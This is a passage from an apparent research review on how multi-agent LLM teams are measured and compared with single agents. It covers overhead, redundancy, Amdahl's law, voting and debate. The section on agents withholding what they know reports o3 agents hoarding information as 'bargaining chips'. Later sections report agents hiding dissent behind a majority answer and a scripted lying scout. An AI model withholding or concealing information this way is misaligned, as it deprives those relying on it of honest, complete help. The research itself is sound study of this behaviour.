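An invented example shows how these measures can give conflicting results. The task is to list the directors of six companies, three of which have recently changed their boards. For each of these three, an agent has a 15% chance of reading an out-of-date page. Every lookup, assignment, report or final answer takes one turn and one minute.

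A single agent makes six lookups and writes the answer. Each of the two teams has an orchestrator and three subagents that work at the same time. The orchestrator spends one turn assigning the work and one combining it, and each subagent spends one turn reporting. In the first team, each subagent looks up two companies. In the second, each looks up three, so that two subagents check each company with a new board. If their lists differ, the orchestrator keeps the more recent one.

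| | Single agent | Team without overlap | Team with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Turns | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Finishing time | 7 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Chance that all six lists are right | 61% | 61% | 93% |
| Overhead | 0% | 57% | 100% |
| Redundancy (share of companies looked up twice) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Efficiency | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Task-level error amplification | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
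| Parallelism rate | – | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Parallelism gain | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The team with overlap has higher overhead than the other team, but it is more efficient because it gets many more lists right. The single agent is the most efficient of all, although it makes a mistake in 39% of runs and finishes last. The overlapping team is the better choice when the list must be correct, but the other team is better for a quick first draft.

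Parallelism gain is the most misleading figure here. It is slightly higher for the team with overlap, even though that team takes a minute longer to finish. The gain compares a team with the same team doing all its work in series, so extra work done in parallel raises it even when the work is unnecessary. Compared with the single agent, the team without overlap is only 1.4 times as fast, and the team with overlap 1.2 times. Gao and colleagues say that a good orchestrator saves time partly by avoiding repeated execution, but their formula does not measure whether it has done so. Finishing time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. Some developers now use the critical path in training rewards.

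### Measures of which steps could go

Other researchers look inside a run for steps that it could have done without. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundant or Necessary?*, introduced a test set called RedundancyBench for this purpose. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ completes its task and 0 if it does not. Step t is redundant if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ without step t) = 1

A step in a successful run is redundant if the run would still have succeeded without it. The test set contains 200 successful customer-service runs with more than 8,000 steps. It covers four types of redundancy: calls that fail by accident, exact duplicates of earlier calls, calls that are irrelevant or cannot work, and exploratory calls that do not contribute directly to the result. Hu, Yang and colleagues added some of the redundant steps artificially, so the data do not show how often redundancy occurs naturally.

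This definition can overstate how much of a team's work could be removed, because it applies to each step separately. Suppose that in one run of the overlapping team, agent A read an old page for company 1 and agent C read the current one. The list would still be right if any one of five lookups were removed: A's lookup of company 1, the two of company 3 and the two of company 5. The formula therefore counts five of the nine lookups as redundant, but removing all five would leave companies 3 and 5 with no lookup. At most three could be removed together. Hu, Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with exact duplicates by labelling only the later call as redundant, but calls made by agents working in parallel may have no clear order.

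Redundant steps are also hard to find. Six experts labelled the runs using simple rules, and typically needed about an hour per run. Language models did poorly at the same task. The best method scored 24.88% on a measure that penalizes both missed redundant steps and false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 4.25% when it saw each step on its own and 16.69% when it saw the whole run, so context helps, but a swarm's full record would be far longer than these runs.

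Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, looked for wasted text within steps as well as wasted steps. They recorded the work of six leading models on customer service, programming and general tool use. Another model then read each record as a judge and marked any text that could go without losing useful work. It sorted this text into four categories:

- **Restating:** repeating information that is already in the agent's context, such as the plan.
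- **Duplicate fetching:** using a tool to get information that the agent already has and that hasn't changed.
- **Padding:** text that does nothing for the task, such as announcing an action just before doing it.
- **Detours:** exploration that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary.

Zeng and colleagues call the first three strict waste, because an agent could have avoided them with what it knew at the time. Across all runs, the judge marked about 18% of output tokens as waste. Detours made up most of this for almost every model, so the share of strict waste was smaller. The amount of waste varied more between sets of tasks than between models.

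Unusually, Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the text they marked as waste was dispensable. They used Kimi K3 because it shows its full reasoning. They deleted the strict waste partway through a run and let the agent continue. In programming tasks, the deletion didn't change the success rate at any of the three points they tried. In general tool use, the success rate fell from 75.3% to 65.6% when they deleted the waste after the first turn, but hardly changed when they deleted it later. They also checked whether deleting waste from earlier reasoning changed what the agent did next. In programming, they found a significant change in 3.0% of turns, no more than the 5% expected by chance at their significance threshold, compared with 25.0% when they deleted all earlier reasoning. In general tool use, the figures were 10.5% and 37.9%.

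In a further test, a judge removed restated and padded reasoning while the agent was still working.

| Reasoning deleted | Programming tasks solved | General tool-use tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restating and padding (41% and 46% of reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

The 41% and 46% are much larger than the 18% because they cover only one model's reasoning on two sets of tasks, whereas the 18% covers the output of all the models. Together these tests are good evidence that the judge can recognize strict waste, at least in Kimi K3. They provide less evidence about detours, which Zeng and colleagues did not delete.

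All of these runs had a single agent, and the categories would miss much of the duplication in a swarm. In the invented run, two agents looked up company 3. Neither had seen the other's result, so neither fetched anything it already had, and a judge reading each agent's record separately would find no duplicate fetching. The judge would need to read all the records together and know which agent changed which file and when, because an agent often has to reread a file after another agent has edited it.

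Estimates of waste also depend heavily on the definition. *CARE-PO* (2026) counts a tool call as redundant if an agent could have skipped it or merged it with a neighbouring call. A judge applying this test found that 61% of a model's calls were removable. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measures how much of the end of a model's reasoning can be cut before it stops giving the right answer. If a model would have answered correctly after two of its ten steps, redundancy is 80%, even if it used the other eight to check the answer. The first percentage is a share of calls and the second a share of reasoning steps, and neither can be compared directly with the 18%.

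The amount of redundancy also doesn't measure how much harm it does. *CARE-PO* sorts redundant calls into three forms. Among runs with any redundancy, the most common form appeared in 90.7%, and 42.2% of the runs with that form ended in a wrong answer. The rarest form appeared in 41.5%, but 73.7% of the runs with that form ended in a wrong answer. In one example of the rarest form, an agent's search results included a link to the right World Bank table six times, but the agent kept searching and never opened the table.

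### Repetition as a check

Repeated work can catch errors, as it did for the overlapping team. Kim and colleagues tested for this effect with a regression, a statistical model that predicts success from 19 features of the configurations. Redundancy alone had no detectable effect (coefficient 0.006, p = 0.78). Redundancy multiplied by the number of agents had a small positive effect (0.024, p = 0.034), which they take as a sign that repeated work helps correct errors when more agents take part.

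The evidence for a combined effect of redundancy and team size is weak. With 19 features, one or two may pass the usual threshold by luck, and this effect does not survive the correction for that. Each arrangement was also given a single redundancy value for every model and task, so the regression had only five different values, and the arrangements differ in many ways besides redundancy. The data came from teams of no more than four agents, which is a small range from which to draw conclusions about growth.

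Kim and colleagues estimate that a redundancy of 0.50 gives a team of four a benefit of about 5%, which they get by multiplying a regression coefficient of 0.024 by 0.50 and by 4. But they rescaled all the features before fitting the regression, so the coefficient doesn't apply to the original values. They warn about this for another coefficient in the same model.

Repetition works as a check only if the agents make different mistakes. In the invented example, the second lookup raised the chance of a correct result from 61% to 93% because the two agents misread pages independently. If they were copies that always chose the same out-of-date page, the chance would stay at 61%. Redundancy would still be 0.50, but efficiency would fall from 0.47 to 0.31, and all three extra lookups would be wasted. Similarity between agents therefore leads to more repeated work and makes the repeats less useful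 as checks.

A low number of conflicts is just as ambiguous, because agents can avoid conflicts without working together. Independent teams have no coordination failures because their agents have nothing to coordinate. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, some of the newer models avoided clashes mainly by staying out of one another's files. Both groups would score well on an evaluation that counted only conflicts.

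### Judging work in hindsight

Suppose an agent has to find a document that is equally likely to be in any of ten folders. It will open 5.5 folders on average. In hindsight, only the last folder was needed, so on average 4.5 of the 5.5 steps, or 82%, appear wasted. No search method could lower this figure, because the agent did not know where the document was.

Researchers disagree about how to treat such steps. *DetourBench* (2026) compares each successful run with the smallest number of actions that could have solved the problem. This standard is exact but may assume information the agent did not have. RedundancyBench also counts exploratory steps as redundant. In one of its examples, a customer wants to cancel flight FA-1003 and the agent looks up FA-1002 as well. *LAMB* (2026) instead judges each action only by what the agent knew beforehand. It counts an action as redundant if the action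 reveals nothing new, makes no useful change and prepares for no later step, so looking somewhere unexplored is not redundant even when a shorter route existed.

*LAMB* judges each step by what seemed reasonable at the time, which is fairer to the agent but can miss inefficiency that is only visible across the whole run. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to reach what they needed. They produced substantially more text, yet the measured share of waste went down because the judge considered many of the individual retries reasonable.

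For a swarm, the value of a failed search also depends on whether the agent shares the result. If ten agents each open one folder and nine find nothing, those nine results rule out nine places. If the question is whether the document exists at all, ruling out places is the task itself. But if an agent finds nothing in a folder and doesn't report it, the others may open it again, and a worthwhile search becomes useless to the group.

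## Controlled comparisons of teams and single agents

Suppose one agent solves 40% of a set of programming tasks and a team of four solves 60%. Teamwork may explain the difference, but the team also used about four times as much computation. If the single agent tried each task four times, with an independent 40% chance of success each time, at least one attempt would succeed on about 87% of the tasks (1 − 0.6⁴), and automatic tests could identify the successful attempts. That would beat the team's 60% with about the same amount of computation. Repeated attempts by one model are rarely this independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a fair comparison still has to give the single agent as much computation as the whole team.

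Researchers can measure that budget in tokens, money, steps or elapsed time, and the choice affects whether the team or the single agent does better. Equal time favours the team, because ten agents can use ten times as many tokens in an hour as one. The single agent has the advantage when tokens are equal, because every team member has to read instructions and messages before starting work. Somebody with a deadline may reasonably care only about time, but researchers have to match computation to learn whether coordination adds anything beyond extra computation. Even then, a single agent may be unable to use a very large budget, because its context window fills up.

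### How much time a team can save

Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits how much faster a team can finish a fixed job, even if its coordination is perfect and free. If the agents can share a fraction p of the work and the rest has to happen in sequence, then s agents can be at most this many times as fast as one:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a job would take one agent ten hours, and two of those hours are sequential work, then p is 0.8. Four agents need at least 2 + 8/4 = 4 hours, so they are at most 2.5 times as fast as one. Ten agents need at least 2.8 hours, and a hundred need just over two. The sequential part takes two hours however many agents join, so no team can be more than five times as fast as one agent.

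Amdahl's limit is less severe when a bigger team takes on a bigger job. If 100 agents work in parallel for eight hours after two hours of sequential work, they finish in ten hours what would take one agent 802 hours. Computer scientists call this Gustafson's law. The limit matters most for a swarm with a fixed goal and a long critical path.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to write 20 small Python functions for a mathematics library, a data analysis or a drawing program. In the most parallel version of each task, 18 of the functions were independent of one another, and the law limits the speedup from five agents to about 3.6 times. In the mixed version, ten functions formed a chain in which each needed the one before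 it, and the limit is about 1.7 times. In the most sequential version, 16 functions formed such a chain, and the limit is about 1.2 times.

In one experiment, a program assigned the functions beforehand, giving each chain to a single agent. The speedups followed the predicted order, and teams gained almost nothing on the most sequential tasks. On the most parallel tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not significantly below it.

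In the other experiment, the agents chose their own functions. They could send messages, see who had claimed what, and rely on file locks.

| Median across all runs | Assigned tasks | Self-chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over a single agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means the typical run with self-chosen tasks took longer than one agent working alone. Agents overwrote each other's files and started functions before the ones they depended on were ready. In one Gemini run, all three agents claimed the same number-formatting function, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned on three. In another run, a Claude agent sent the same message 13 rounds in a row, saying it was still blocked. The one advantage of letting agents choose their own tasks was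 that faster agents could pick up work that a slow one had not reached.

Teams also used more tokens. On average, on the most sequential tasks, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent, with a speedup of only 1.13 times. When agents chose their own work, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

This is good evidence that a division of labour fixed in advance can beat one that agents improvise, even when they have locks and a shared task list. The size of the advantage is less certain. The program that assigned the work was given every dependency and used no tokens, whereas an orchestrator would have to work out the dependencies and might get them wrong. But Mieczkowski and colleagues also reran the runs that did not finish within the limit, and all 91 reruns were for teams that chose their own tasks, so leaving out the unfinished runs makes those teams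 look better than they were.

### Gains on financial analysis and losses on planning

Amdahl's law covers only time, but Kim and colleagues compared how often teams and single agents succeed. They used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These ranged from GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They changed only the model and the arrangement of agents, keeping the prompts and tools the same. Most teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the arrangement called for one.

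| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
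| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The centralized team had a relative gain of 81% on financial analysis, and the losses on planning ranged from 39% to 70%. Across all tasks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. A single agent worked through these sources one at a time and didn't cover enough of them. In the planning tasks, an agent crafts an item in Minecraft, and each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory (which every agent could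 already see) and a third to craft the wall, so two of the three jobs were unnecessary.

Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with that. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded about equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), yet single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. A single agent could also take at most ten steps, while the three subagents in a centralized team could take up to 45 in total. Perhaps the match covered reasoning but left out the messages and documents that the agents read.

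If the teams had more computation, some of their gain on financial analysis may come from that. Their losses on planning are harder to attribute to a difference in computation, because they occurred despite any such advantage. But the subagents in centralized teams worked in bursts of at most three steps, which may have hurt them on tasks with a strict order. A team with better settings might lose less.

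### Predicting when a team will help

Kim and colleagues also used their regression equation to predict success rates. The equation includes the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single-agent score, and measures such as overhead and redundancy. It accounted for 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). In the first version of the paper, which had 180 configurations and lacked the software and command-line tasks, the figure was 51%. Two of the equation's main effects also shrank when the data grew. In rescaled units, the tendency of extra agents to help less where a single agent already does well went from −0.408 to −0.236, and the interaction between a team's efficiency and the number of tools went from −0.330 to −0.096.

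The measures of coordination add very little to the prediction. A simple equation with capability, tools and number of agents accounts for 36.0% of the variation, and the 16 extra terms in the full equation raise this to 37.3%. The simple equation also scores better on AIC, a standard criterion that penalizes extra terms.

Choosing the best arrangement is easier than predicting its exact score. The full equation correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 54% for an equation based on capability alone and 20% for a random choice. But these configurations came from the same kinds of task as the ones used for fitting. The first version of the paper reported excellent predictions (R² = 0.89) for kinds of task not used for fitting. The latest version omits that figure and describes success rates on new kinds of task as hard to predict.

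Kim and colleagues consider their most reliable finding to be that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The statistical support for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. The single-agent score by itself passes their strictest test, but this shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team as well. Evidence of a threshold would have to come from the term that multiplies that score by the number of agents, which does not pass the test (p = 0.105).

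They also report that the threshold fitted 15 of 16 new cases, each a model tested on software or command-line tasks. But each score came from 20 tasks and could easily be off by 20 percentage points. A single agent that scored low through bad luck would probably lose to the best of four teams, and one that scored high through good luck would probably win. Chance could therefore produce much the same pattern even if there were no threshold.

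Either difficulty or divisibility could explain the contrast, because financial analysis was hard for a single agent and easy to divide, while planning was the reverse. The command-line tasks help to separate the two properties. Single agents succeeded on only 34% of these tasks, well below the threshold, but three of the four kinds of team did worse still, so a low single-agent score is not enough to justify a team.

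### When each agent holds half the facts

Dividing a task usually divides the information about it too. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts the performance of a pair of agents. They built 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and meeting schedules, and split each puzzle into two partial views, neither of which was enough to solve it. A single agent saw the whole puzzle, gave an answer and could revise it once. Two copies of the same model each saw one view and could exchange messages up to 50 times.

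The pair's loss is the fall in score as a share of the single agent's score:

loss = (single score − pair score) / single score

The loss averaged 28% across eleven models. It was 44% on spatial puzzles, 24% on questions about relationships and 15% on puzzles with constraints, such as scheduling. Here the unequal budgets favoured the pair, which could keep talking long after the single agent had finished.

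Sun and colleagues also gave both partial views to one agent, which had to merge them by itself.

| Puzzle type | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relationships | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

Having to merge the views hurt a single agent's performance very little, so between 80% and 86% of the loss came from having to merge them through conversation. One remedy would be for an agent to send its entire view to its partner, which would then be in nearly the same position as the agent in the middle column. In a seven-by-seven maze, the view would fit in one short message. Sun and colleagues did not test this remedy, and it would fail when the material is too large for one context window, which is one of the main reasons for using a team.

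To find out where the conversations failed, they had a language model describe 700 failures, grouped the descriptions by similarity, and arranged the groups into four stages:

1. Grounding. An agent states something that neither view contains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its own street map and reported walls that did not exist.
2. Querying. Neither agent asks for what it lacks. Two GPT-4o-mini agents took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, never asked each other for a specific fact, and got one of twelve entries right.
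3. Integration. The agents never write down a combined picture. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents ended a maze after agreeing on their first move.
4. Re-derivation. Nobody reworks the answer before the pair accepts it. Another DeepSeek agent drew a combined map, proposed a route straight through a wall on that map, and ended the conversation before its partner could reply.

About two-thirds of failed conversations went wrong at two or more of these stages, but 13% went wrong at none of them, so the stages don't account for every failure. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because a language model assigned them and its agreement with human experts was fairly good for the first three stages but only moderate for re-derivation.

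An experiment with prompts gives better evidence that the stages matter. Sun and colleagues told the agents to cite a source for each claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined facts, and recompute the answer before accepting it. Together, the instructions recovered 38% of the loss, give or take 14 percentage points. The agents recovered only 10% without the instruction to recompute, but still recovered 36% without the one to write out the combined facts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on checking the answer by recomputing it. The size of the improvement is less clear, since the average rise in score is 0.079 in the main results but 0.037 in an appendix.

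### When agents withhold what they know

The pairs in these puzzles had every reason to help each other but often failed to ask for help. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, agents lost nothing by sharing, and a public directory showed which agent held each piece of information. Yadav and colleagues compared the agents with the simple program that always asked, shared and submitted, rather than with a single agent.

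Yadav and colleagues greatly improved o3's results by having software answer every request. They also tried the opposite, with software making all the requests and the agents deciding whether to answer. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% of the program's output and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 91%, but OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, o3-mini and o3 reached only 19%, 17% and 15%.

The agents' private notes suggest that o3 was often bargaining. Yadav and colleagues found talk of withholding or leverage in 39% of o3's notes, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market. Such notes may rationalize a choice rather than cause it, but these match what the agents did.

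The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. It reached 50% of the program's output when it made its own requests, and it answered 95% of the requests it received. Its output fell to 17% when software made the requests instead. A model unwilling to help should have done badly both times. The software asked every holder of every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the volume of requests.

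A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared almost tripled o3's output, to about half of the program's. An explicit list of what to do raised its output by 83%. Hiding the other agents' earnings and each agent's own earlier notes raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. No single remedy therefore suits every model, even when agents lose nothing by helping.

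### Older systems and newer models

Cemri and colleagues published a widely used catalogue of team failures in 2025, before most of the models in these experiments existed. As Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, describe it, annotators read the records of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and labelled what had gone wrong. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, a score that discounts agreement by chance:

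kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree on half of the labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed on 94%.

The catalogue has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. About 42% of failures came from the specification, such as vague roles or no stopping rule. Another 37% came from misalignment between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions, and 21% came from poor checking or stopping too early. The high kappa shows that the annotators used the labels consistently, but not that teamwork caused the failures. A single agent can also misread a vague instruction or stop too early, and only the misalignment failures clearly require more than one agent.

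The largest group in this catalogue is mainly faults in what people designed, so adding structure can create problems as well as solve them. Kim and colleagues, who built on the catalogue, found coordination failures in 1.8% of cases for centralized teams, 3.2% for decentralized teams, and 12.4% for hybrid teams, which had the most complicated structure.

Newer models may follow vague specifications better, and the strongest models that Sun and colleagues tested lost much less than the average of 28%. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, a loss of about 6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 8%. The weakest models lost roughly half. Sun and colleagues conclude that the loss falls steadily as capability rises, but their chart ranks the models by average loss rather than by a separate measure of capability, so some of the steady trend comes from the ranking itself. GPT-5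 also scored lower with a weak partner, between 0.71 and 0.76 when paired with GPT-4.1 nano.

This seems to conflict with Yadav and colleagues' study, which found no clear link between capability and output, but the two tests differ. In the puzzles, both agents worked on one answer, while each agent in Yadav and colleagues' study also had its own earnings to consider. Better models may be better at combining facts without being more willing to share them. It is also possible that newer OpenAI models no longer bargain as o3 did.

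Kim and colleagues reran their web research tasks on three newer models.

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Hybrid team, predicted | Hybrid team, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 56% | 40% |

The equation wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid team would do best. The two Gemini models gained about 40% from working in the best team, compared with an average of 9% for the older models on the same tasks, so newer models do not always benefit less from teams. Gemini 3 Flash solved 80% of the software tasks alone, and no team of its copies did better. Kim and colleagues did not test newer models on the financial and planning tasks, which had produced the largest gain and the largest losses.

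None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, and the largest team had ten agents. When Kim and colleagues varied the team size for two Gemini models, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with more. They also fitted a formula for the number of turns a team takes, using teams of at most four agents. The number rises from about 7 for one agent to a projected 157 for ten. The formula is a weak guide to swarms of hundreds, especially those in which most agents never talk to each other.

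## Experiments on whether groups of agents reach correct answers

Developers often ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer. If nine agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Adding more agents brings that figure closer to 100%. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. But if each agent has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of nine will be right about 27% of the time, and adding agents makes the result worse. Pooling judgements therefore helps when the members do better than chance and make different mistakes.

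*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that when a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. For example, if each agent solves a mathematics problem 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes, the correct number will still usually get the most votes.

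### How many independent opinions a group has

Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail on the same questions. If v is the variance of one agent's vote, the variance of the average of n votes is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), a formula that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses to explain why adding agents may not help. The average of m independent votes would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

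effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 agents with r = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about three. However many agents join, the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. At that level, if each agent gets 30% of questions wrong, the chance that a second agent is wrong rises from 30% to 51% when the first is wrong.

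The effective number describes how much the vote varies and does not directly give the majority's accuracy. But according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), correlated errors also limit accuracy, so even a very large committee keeps making some errors. If one model attempts the same question enough times, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

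*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven developers. The tasks included judging whether one sentence followed from another. On the main set of 1,000 questions, r averaged 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

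Using models from different companies helped little. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking all the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But the effective number was also about two on a different test, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

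*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In both studies, the researchers used the correct answers to identify the best model, so somebody who doesn't know which model is best may still prefer a vote.

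*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that telling each copy of a model in a swarm to approach the problem differently did not help in competition mathematics. Such instructions are meant to make the copies' errors differ.

### Voting compared with debate

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds before a final vote. Debate often beats a single agent but uses more computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models in debates with three agents and three rounds. Debate raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics, 6.6 on a broad knowledge test and 5.7 on common-sense questions. It had no advantage over a vote among nine independent attempts by the same model. The debates also used 3.4 times as many tokens as the nine attempts combined, because agents kept rereading the transcript.

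Debate can correct a mistaken majority. In the same experiments, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of copies of one model overturned 42.9%. But agents also persuade each other of wrong answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate made unanimous errors more common and that the effective number of independent voters fell over repeated rounds. A unanimous answer may therefore deserve less confidence after a long debate than when the agents never talked.

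*When Debate Helps* (2026) gives two conditions for debate to do better than voting. Some agent has to propose a correct answer, and the group has to choose by checking the proposals instead of counting how many agents repeat each one.

### When the evidence is split between agents

Voting is of little use if each agent has only part of the evidence and that part is misleading. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose a refuge. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent then has one further fact:

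- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice because the group can still reach it by road. No agent can work this out alone, and nobody has told the agents that their information differs.

In three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 1% of the time before discussion and 23% afterwards, compared with 73% when they had all the facts. Human groups improved from 13% to 39%, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% and single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Larger groups did worse. Simple communication rules improved the results substantially, so the models could use the facts once an agent had raised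 them.

Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026. It split the facts about a hiring, investment or property decision among four agents so that the shared evidence favoured the worse of two options. The agents discussed the decision and then voted. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If ties count as failures, four agents voting at random would choose the better option 31% of the time, so the other models' groups did about as well as chance or worse.

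The Mythos 5 result is important evidence for the view that capable models will learn to coordinate by themselves. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with intelligence, although the scores suggest a large jump at the top more than a steady rise. Li and colleagues tested older models and found that neither size nor individual accuracy reliably predicted how well a group would do. Mythos 5 groups still failed about 15% of the time on decisions that one fully informed agent almost never got wrong.

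### Why agents keep useful facts to themselves

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a simple model of when discussion can rescue a group from a wrong majority. It uses three rates:

- c is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view and states the majority's answer.
- a is how often an agent that hides its view then adopts the majority's answer privately too.
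- g is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the correct answer.

Suppose nearly everyone is wrong. Each round, the small correct minority loses a share c × a of its members, who hide their view and then give it up. It also grows by (1 − c) × g through open disagreement. The minority grows overall only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that

c < g / (g + a)

With g = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, the correct minority disappears.

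To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues asked agents for a public answer and a separate private one. Across nine models, discussion helped less the further a team was above its limit. The pattern held on two of three outside tests. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hiding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. The private answers may not show what a model believes, but the experimenters also controlled hiding directly. When they forced every dissenting agent to state the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost vanished.

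Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, hid their disagreement less often. But they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared facts that supported their own choice. The weaker GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion. Turning reasoning off while keeping the model the same also increased the gain from discussion. These results suggest that a change that improves an agent's own answers may not improve the group's.

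### When one source is lying

Agents that readily believe a lone dissenter would do better on hidden profiles, but they would be easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this with a listener that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

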